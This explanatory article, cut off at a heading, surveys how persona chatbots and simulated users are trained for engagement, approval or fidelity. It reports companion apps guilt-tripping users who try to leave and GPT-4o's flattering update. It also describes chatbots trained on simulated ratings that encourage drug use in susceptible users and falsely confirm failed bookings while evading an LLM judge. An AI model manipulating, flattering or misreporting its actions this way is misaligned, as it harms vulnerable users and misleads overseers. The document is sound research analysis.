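# What simulated people are trained to do: engagement, approval and accuracy as objectives for AI personas, synthetic respondents and simulated users

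## Simulated people and the objectives they are trained on

A simulated person is a computer program that produces words or choices in place of a human. The program is now usually a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and researchers use these models in three roles.

A persona chatbot plays a character for a real person to talk to, such as an invented friend in a companion app. A synthetic respondent answers survey or interview questions in place of a person. For example, a yoghurt maker might ask five hundred generated shoppers about a new flavour before paying for a real panel. A synthetic respondent that draws on data about one particular real person, such as an interview transcript, is called a digital twin. A simulated user takes the human side of a conversation with another AI system. An airline might test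 a booking assistant before launch by having a model pose as a traveller with a cancelled flight several thousand times.

Much of the appeal of simulated people is their low cost. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) puts the cost of recruiting people through commercial platforms at $18 to $61 per participant-hour, compared with about two cents per hour for a simulated persona. Whether the simulation is worth using depends on how closely the model resembles the people it represents. That depends a good deal on the model's objective, which is the quantity it is trained to increase or the error it is trained to reduce.

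Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named the survey use "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They took the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and wrote each as a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text where the answer would come. The speakers in a model's training text do not match the electorate, so the backstories had to come from a representative survey. The model supplied P(V|B), the probability of a vote V given a backstory B, and the survey supplied P(B), how common that backstory is. Argyle and colleagues warned that success with groups did not imply that the model could simulate a specific individual, a warning that later users have not always kept in mind.

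### From predicting text to playing a part

Training begins with next-word prediction. The model reads human writing and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to word fragments called tokens). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess costs far more than a hesitant one. The text comes from an enormous number of authors, and a model that must predict all of them does best by keeping many possible speakers in play. Kang describes the target as a mixture,

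p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz,

where u is the next utterance, c is the context so far, and z stands for whatever is unknown about the author, such as identity, beliefs and intentions. Kang does not claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that good prediction leads it to behave somewhat as if it did.

Developers then turn the text predictor, which can write in many voices, into an assistant with one helpful, orderly voice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as teaching the model to play one particular character. Instruction tuning continues the training on curated conversations in which an assistant does as the user asks. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers that people rated higher, usually using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings and then scores the first model's output.

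Developers can turn an assistant into a simulated person in two ways. The easier is a persona prompt, an instruction such as "You are a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio". A prompt changes the model's input but not its internal settings, so the model keeps whatever tendencies the assistant training rewarded. The other is fine-tuning, further training on a chosen set of examples, which changes the settings and can introduce a new objective. Developers can also skip the assistant stage and fine-tune the plain text predictor, which Kang thinks is the better starting point.

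In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how much models prompted to play a user still behave like assistants. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant claimed not to know and asked the user for the answer. A person asking the question would normally not know the answer, but the prompted models slipped back into the assistant's role and tried to give one in about 20 to 60% of conversations, depending on the model. Naous and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict the human turns in about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and these models stayed in the user's role more than 90% of the time.

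The loss of variety also appears in an even simpler set-up. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model correctly described a 70/30 split between two answers when asked for the split, but gave the majority answer in all 200 calls when asked for one answer at a time. A survey built from those calls would have contained no minority answers.

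Assistant training influences how a model plays a persona but does not fully determine it. Lu and colleagues found that models typically took on roles such as lawyer or researcher while still identifying as an AI, but long emotional conversations could move the same models far from the assistant character. No one has shown that assistant training accounts for all the uniformity of synthetic respondents. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured that uniformity in two current models and described preference tuning only as a plausible mechanism.

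### Five families of objective

Some objectives depend on the listener's reaction. Engagement is how much people use a system, measured by conversation length, return visits, clicks or likes. Approval is a rating given by a person or predicted by a reward model. Neither score directly measures whether the character says what the kind of person it represents would say.

Other objectives compare the model's output with a record of people's answers, such as survey responses, or of their behaviour, such as purchases and clicks. The remaining objectives measure indistinguishability from a person, with a score that rises when a human or machine judge takes the output for human. Argyle and colleagues used a test of this kind to check GPT-3, and their evaluators attributed 61.7% of the human-written word lists and 61.2% of the generated ones to humans. A model can pass such a test without sounding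 like the person it is meant to simulate.

The question "Did you finish the online course?" shows how these objectives can diverge. Dana, an imaginary learner, signed up for a twelve-week course and stopped in week four. In a later survey, she ticked "yes" out of embarrassment. The course designer now asks a model playing Dana the same question.

| Objective | An answer that would score well | Reason |
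|---|---|---|
| Engagement | "Sort of! Guess which week nearly broke me." | It invites another message |
| Approval | "Yes, and I learned a lot." | The designer likes to hear it |
| Match to recorded answers | "Yes." | Dana ticked "yes" |
| Match to recorded behaviour | "No, I stopped in week four." | Her course log ends there |
| Indistinguishability | "lol no, got to like week 4", or an equally casual yes | It reads like a person typing |

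Even within one family of objectives, the scoring rule matters. Suppose that 70 of every 100 learners like Dana answer "no". A model that earns a point for each correct guess does best by answering "no" every time, which gets 70 right. If it answered "no" at random 70% of the time, to match the group, it would get only 58 right on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An objective of plain accuracy therefore rewards the model for never giving the minority's answer. The logarithmic penalty used in next-word prediction is instead lowest on average when the model assigns "no" a probability of exactly 0.7.

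*Market Research Shortcut* (ArnoldIT, 2024) describes a real case similar to the illustration. Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, a user-research firm, compared real people with synthetic users from ChatGPT and from a start-up's tool. According to Radical Product, a synthetic user's answers described completing all its courses and enjoying the discussion forums, whereas the real users often left courses unfinished and avoided the forums. Radical Product also points out that Nielsen Norman Group sells research with real users and so had an interest in the result. The test was small, and it does not identify which stage of training produced the synthetic user's answers.

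### Levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulated person's answers or actions match those of the real people it represents. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers check fidelity and found that they compare quite different things, from single answers to the results of whole experiments. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

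The most demanding comparison is with an individual's own answers. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes digital twins that a research team built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The twins reproduced their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later, a baseline known as test-retest reliability. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68%, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%.

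That figure seems hard to reconcile with the results of Suchecki and Florès. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The synthetic answers had a correlation with the matched person's answers of only 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Their correlation with the estimated average answer of people who shared the profile was 0.59 and 0.55, higher than the 0.44 that the real people themselves reached. Part of the difference from the Stanford result may come from the input, since an interview contains far more information than a list of attributes. Part comes from the measure, because if nine in ten people give the same answer, a model that always gives it is 90% accurate but cannot identify who answers differently.

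A group's response distribution, the shares of the group that choose each answer, is easier to match than each person's answers. If a hundred people's true answers were reassigned to the wrong people, the shares would still be exactly right, but nearly everyone would be misrepresented. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) makes this distinction about its own findings, which concern ratings across many people and do not test individual accuracy.

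Shuffling the answers to each question separately would preserve the share of each answer but destroy the relations between questions, such as the tendency of people who distrust parliament to distrust the courts as well. Language models tend to make the opposite error and tie the answers together too tightly. Suchecki and Florès calculated that the 15 answers contained nearly ten independent patterns for the real respondents and about five for each model. The persona also produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the human ones. Anyone who uses such data to look for differences within a segment, say among young urban liberals, will mostly recover the profile the model was given.

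Experimenters care instead about the effect of a change in wording or treatment. One large comparison in the review by Hullman and colleagues covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The second figure makes the first much less reassuring, because a method that finds effects nearly everywhere will also find the real ones.

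Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, identify another problem with simulated experiments, which is that the treatment can change who the simulated participant is. In a real trial, assignment to a treatment cannot change who the participant already was. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach speaks in technical terms, the model may fill in the unstated details of a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks generally, those of a less active man. A difference in satisfaction between the coaches may then arise because the model is playing two different men. Lin and colleagues tested for this problem by asking simulated people about traits that no treatment could change, such as race, and found that the answers shifted with the treatment in several families of models.

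Predicting actual behaviour is another separate task, because Dana's course log doesn't match what she ticks in a survey. For a simulated user, the behaviour is the conversation, and Kang asks whether the model resists, clarifies and disengages as people do. Naous and colleagues tested the decision to stop, using a score out of 100 that rewards ending a chat where the real person ended it. Their larger fine-tuned model scored 63.5, and no prompted assistant scored much above 15.

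### Flattery and fabrication

Flattery, or sycophancy in the technical literature, means telling the listener what pleases them instead of what is true or what the represented person would say. Depending on the role, the listener may be a lonely user, a client who has paid for a survey, or an assistant under test whose every suggestion the simulated user accepts. A warm answer is not flattery if the real person would have given it, but a harsh answer can be flattery if it tells a client what they hope to hear, such as that a rival's product is bad.

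Fabrication covers both a false statement made to a user and an answer given in a person's name that no evidence about that person or group supports. Being generated does not make an answer a fabrication, because a model generates every answer that a simulated person gives, including the accurate ones. If Dana's digital twin has her course log, "I stopped in week four" is a generated answer with good evidence behind it. "I stopped because my father fell ill" has no evidence behind it, and it would be a fabrication even if her father happened to have been ill. An answer can also be both flattery and fabrication, such as "I learned a lot" said to please the designer.

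Evidence about a group supports claims about the group. If seven in ten learners similar to Dana say "no", a set of synthetic respondents may fairly answer "no" in that proportion, but that doesn't justify attributing any one of those answers to Dana. The results of Suchecki and Florès suggest that commercial digital twins built from profile data routinely risk this misattribution, because they give close to the profile's typical answer under an individual's name.

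Whether a persona chatbot's statement misleads a user depends on what the user believes. A character's invented home town misleads nobody who knows that the character is fictional, but its claim to be a licensed therapist misleads a user who takes it as fact. "I missed you today" is harder to classify, since most users know that a program wrote it, but some may still chat for longer because of it.

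## Chatbots tuned to keep people talking or pleased: Chai and GPT-4o

The person who talks to a persona chatbot is usually also the customer. A companion app that sells advertising or subscriptions earns more when people talk longer and come back more often, and its logs record both. Chai Research runs an app with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes in some detail how the company turned its logs into an objective. The engineering is now mainly of historical interest, but few companies have published their choice of engagement signal so openly.

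### Chai's reward model

Chai used one model to generate replies and another to score them. The first was GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model with six billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. The second was a reward model based on GPT-2, a smaller and older language model. Given the recent conversation and a proposed reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would count as engaging.

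Chai took its labels from what users did after each reply, because paying people to judge thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive. Under one rule, a reply got a 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and a 0 otherwise. Under another, a reply got a 0 if the user pressed the button for a different reply, and a 1 otherwise. A third rule used the star ratings that the app requests for 5% of replies. The labels came from 50 million partial conversations, and reward models trained on more of this data did better.

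When a user sent a message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N sampling, here with N = 4. It makes the character more engaging by selecting among GPT-J's replies, without changing GPT-J itself.

Suppose that a student writes to a character at one in the morning: "Can't sleep. Exam tomorrow." The scores below are invented.

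| Candidate reply | Chance that the user keeps talking | Chance that the user does not ask for another reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the phone down and close your eyes. Good luck!" | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| "Exams are a way to test knowledge." | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| "What's it on?" | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| "Me neither. Want to hear how I nearly got expelled?" | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A reward model that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation selects the expulsion story, while one that predicts whether the user will press the button selects the reply that sends the student to bed. Neither selection uses any information about how the exam goes.

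Irvine and colleagues tested the system by randomly assigning users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model. They report that, in tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method raised mean conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Conversation length is the number of messages a user sends per session, and retention here is the share of users who come back on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The 70% appears in the abstract, but the largest increase in the paper's text and tables is about 54%, for a system that also used a differently fine-tuned GPT-J. The paper is visibly a draft, with some results still given as "X%".

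The retention figure comes from a thirty-day comparison of three reward models, each with its own group of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The difference in retention between the first two rows is larger than the stated margins of error, so a company that wants to maximise "engagement" still has to decide whether it means longer conversations or more returning users. Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to what the character says. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

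The Chai researchers did not measure whether the replies were true, or whether people were less lonely or more dependent after thirty days. A false reassurance gets the same label as a well-founded one if the user replies to both. Truth matters less in a character meant as entertainment than in an assistant, but Chai also offered mentors, and people ask mentors for advice.

Chai later changed its measure. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes retention as a useful industry metric that may not capture what is really of interest, and defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. This measure also reflects only use, so it rises when a user stays up until three in the morning talking to a character.

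### Meta's characters and the limits of a learned reward

Meta has since pursued the same aim with larger models, for the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the chatbot, eight of which Meta released publicly between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to give replies that the reward model scores highly, whereas Chai only filtered replies.

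The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what real users would do, but found the data noisy. They used only two of these predictions, the chance that the user continues within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples.

In week-long tests with randomly assigned users, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and 19.4% in depth (how much people used them, among those who used them at all).

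Version 12 was the exception. On prompts taken from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually had a win rate between 50 and 65%. On prompts from internal testing the win rate was only 43.7%, and among real users depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. A system like this maximises predicted engagement, and with enough optimisation the prediction stops matching actual engagement. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

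That safeguard protects engagement from errors in the reward model. It would not catch a reply that keeps people talking by flattering them. Meta also ran separate safety checks and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But Nie and colleagues' list of the main response characteristics Meta monitored includes positive sentiment, needless refusals and a preachy tone, and not flattery or dependence. Monitoring some of these may discourage honest disagreement, since a character that tells a user they are in the wrong risks sounding preachy.

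### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved tuning GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, for users' approval. GPT-4o normally plays an assistant rather than an invented friend, but the case is relevant to simulated people because many of them are assistants with a persona prompt.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

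Training can favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest critique of a business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the critique wins. But if predicted thumbs-up makes up 30% of the total score, the critique gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the gushing answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours the gushing answer.

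OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

OpenAI had several chances before launch to notice that the updated model had become too eager to please. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence that the update's training had begun to reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. None of the launch checks measured flattery, although OpenAI was already researching related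 problems. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive user data and launched the update.

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for flattery before future launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to add a trial phase for volunteers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

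All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, written within days of the event. The account supports the claim that the thumbs signal contributed but doesn't show how much. Measuring that would require comparing the update with an otherwise identical version without the signal, and OpenAI doesn't describe such a comparison.

Complaints continued after the withdrawal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. One user complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything, including requests for illness statistics that fed the user's health anxiety. Another remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as flattering, which is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's chronology. Noshin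 and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so the posts can't show how common it was, and users' memories of model versions are unreliable. The posts do suggest that many people still encountered the problem, or thought they did, after the rollback.

### Approval and engagement as signals

A thumbs-up is a user's judgement of a reply, whereas sending another message is a behaviour. The two often go together because people tend to continue conversations they like. But a user can also approve of a reply and leave satisfied, or stay to argue with one they strongly dislike.

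Chai's star ratings show that high ratings and longer conversations can be only loosely connected. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. One that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues inferred that avoiding poor replies mattered more than aiming for the top mark.

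Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a more direct experiment on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. They trained three models that differed only in the weight given to one approval signal, the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

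In a live test with at least a million prompts for each model, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores on the helpfulness reward model fell, more so at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. The tension with safety arose partly because people rarely attach a heart to a refusal, so the reward model for hearts gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right.

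The rest of the training was the same, so the weight on hearts is a credible cause of these differences. No one can say the same of the thumbs signal in GPT-4o. The experiment's findings are still limited, because the helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models, not from checks of whether the answers were true, and a bubbly tone isn't necessarily flattery.

Strongly optimising models for heart reactions had the side effect of making them add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so a friendly goodbye was an easy way to get one. A model rewarded for continued conversation would have had little reason to learn this habit, because a goodbye invites the user to leave.

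Approval can still predict later use. New Meta AI users who gave hearts to a share of first-day replies ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. Han and colleagues controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already like a product may both give hearts and return, regardless of the replies.

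### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

When a user tries to leave, a chatbot needs one reply to keep them talking and a different one to please them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest conversations.

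They then audited six popular apps with 200 conversations each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the users in these conversations were simulated.

In the five apps built mainly for companionship or role play, an average of 37.4% of the answers used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none and is not included in the average. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to be hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

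De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work by having 1,161 US adults talk for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then pick a farewell and send it. The companion replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, assigned at random. After the neutral goodbye, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The weakest tactic, a plea not to be abandoned, still led to 0.93 further messages.

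Participants also rated their feelings right after the companion's answer. Curiosity statistically explained part of the teaser's effect. Under every tactic, anger explained some of the additional messages and words but not the additional time, which is consistent with people sending a quick angry reply and then leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. In 250 of the conversations that continued, about 75% of users repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. When the companion said it feared being alone, one participant assured it that it had been "more than enough".

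A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, compared the teaser with a neutral goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The teaser drew extra messages equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment, even though the extra messages would look like success in an engagement log.

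Some of these tactics would eventually drive customers away. In another experiment, people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. Pleading raised that likelihood from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and physical restraint raised it to 74. The teaser left it about the same, at 43. A company that watched only for lost customers might therefore drop pleading and restraint but keep the teaser, which was the most effective tactic.

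These experiments show that the tactics raise engagement, at least for a few minutes, but not that training for engagement produced them. De Freitas and colleagues suggest model optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible origins. Fiction is another plausible source, since possessive lovers in novels talk this way and Chai fine-tuned its 2023 chatbot on novels. Chai had also published an explicit engagement objective, yet its app used the tactics least often of the five, which is hard to explain if engagement training causes them. This doesn't rule out engagement training, because the audit does not reveal what training any of the apps had in 2025. An experiment like the one with hearts could settle the question by training otherwise identical characters with different weights on continued conversation, saying goodbye to each of them, and counting the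 tactics they use.

### Whether longer use means a better product

There is a reasonable case for using engagement as an objective. People return to things that are good for them as well as things that aren't, and a company can't ask every user every day whether a conversation was worth having. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back.

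*Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) offers some evidence that longer conversations can benefit users. When interesting facts were added to a commercial voice assistant that guides people through tasks, conversations became 37% longer and satisfaction ratings rose by 40%. Users also completed 5% more tasks, and 5% more of them came back. The increase in completed tasks is the most persuasive result because it is a benefit outside the conversation. A companion app has no obvious equivalent of a finished task.

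Users report both benefits and harms. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Others on the same forum described depending on ChatGPT's validation, with some comparing it to addiction, and said the same isolated people were most at risk. De Freitas and colleagues criticise how AI companions handle goodbyes, but they also cite their own earlier work in which the companions reduced loneliness.

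Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the usual signals fail when people bring personal problems to a chatbot. A user can tell at once whether code runs, but may learn only weeks later whether advice about a marriage was good. Training needs frequent feedback, so it tends to use what is available after each reply and leaves out any regret that comes later. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from assistants without any gain in well-being, and other research in which flattering models increased dependence.

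As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train and test for longer-term outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. The user would choose whether the model should carry out requests, help think them through or challenge them, and could always overrule it. They present the mode as untested and acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to measure. The proposal goes further than OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction, because people can stay satisfied for a long time with something that does them no good.

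Chai's thirty-day test suggests a more modest improvement. Retention is probably a better sign of value than conversation length, because it gives people time to decide the product isn't worth using. But retention doesn't distinguish users who return because the conversations help from those who return because they have become dependent on them.

Existing rules apply more readily to pressure at a particular moment than to dependence that builds up over months. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics fit definitions in two documents. A 2022 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, describes manipulative designs as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy", and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to subliminal techniques that override choice or awareness. This is an interpretation by marketing researchers, not a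 legal ruling, but it is easy to follow because the user has said they want to leave and the app works against that. The wording is harder to apply to gradual dependence because the user may choose freely to open the app every evening.

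## Models rewarded by simulated users and audiences

Testing whether the pursuit of approval makes a chatbot harmful is awkward with real users, because a positive result means that some of them were harmed. Language models can instead play the users, reading the chatbot's replies and supplying the reward. Researchers have tried this with simulated users who rate a chatbot, and with simulated audiences who choose between sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. In both experiments, researchers found that training for simulated approval can increase false or harmful statements. The implications for real approval depend on whether the simulated judges reward what people would.

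In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied models optimized for ratings from users. The paper appeared about five months before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, and its models are now old. But Williams and colleagues expected manipulation and deception to outlast those models and their training method, because they traced the problem to imperfect feedback.

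### How the simulated users gave feedback

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and in most settings the same model also played the user. The simulated user rated the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 produced a score of 6.

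They then treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down, which makes ten of each out of 160 conversations. They chose this indirect method because the simulated users were very bad at following an instruction to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes a model more likely to write replies like the approved ones and less likely to write ones like those rejected. It needs only single replies marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users rarely compare two replies to the same message. After each round, the updated chatbot held new conversations, received new ratings and was trained again.

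Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling or overspending | Support for the urge, if the user is susceptible | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket | No mention of an error | To hide the failed booking |
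| Action advice | Doubts about trying something risky | Whatever left the user feeling good, including going ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | An opinion | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

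### Harmful encouragement for a few users

The therapy setting had two kinds of user, whom Williams and colleagues called gameable and non-gameable. In the overspending version, the rating prompt for gameable users said that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The prompt for non-gameable users said that they wanted the chatbot to tell them not to overspend. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that gameable users wanted bad advice, and tested how this preference would affect the chatbot during training.

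When every user was susceptible, the chatbot learned to support theft, violence and drug use. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and described it as a temporary loan.

Few real populations would consist entirely of such people, so Williams and colleagues reduced the susceptible share to as little as 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns high ratings from both, whereas giving everyone honest advice loses points with the susceptible users and encouraging everyone loses points with the rest.

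The chatbot identified susceptible users from notes about each user, similar to the memory feature of a commercial assistant. The notes on susceptible users mentioned traits such as great trust in the chatbot's advice. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of these traits by changing only them for one invented man, a restaurant owner three days into giving up methamphetamine. A chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users urged him to take a small dose when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but warned him about relapse when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

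The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users without words such as "dependent" in the notes. In a further test, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the personality traits. In another version there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was susceptible. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

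Standard tests missed most of this. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for flattery and one for toxic language, and the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. One of the flattery benchmarks checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Giving its worst advice only to a few recognisable people would not make a chatbot fail such a test.

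### The booking assistant and the attempted remedies

In the booking setting, the software tool the assistant used to make reservations always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The rating prompt included the line "The user doesn't like errors," and an assistant that admitted the problem tended to get a low score. After training, the assistant often told the user that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

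The assistant's instructions made concealment easier. They included a direction to handle errors gracefully and a note that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. But they also prohibited giving ticket details that had not come from a successful booking call, so a false confirmation still broke a rule.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy, first mixing examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. In the therapy setting, the extra examples made the chatbot look better on the benchmarks without making it much safer for susceptible users, which could give a developer false confidence.

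They also used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming false success but made it more likely to talk users out of booking. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, but it still let through many replies that avoided the error by questioning the trip. The simulated users also approved of those replies, so training reinforced them. Users might eventually discover a false confirmation, but they may never learn that an assistant raised concerns about the weather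 to avoid reporting an error.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy setting, where the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations but the chatbot learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

### Competing for a simulated audience

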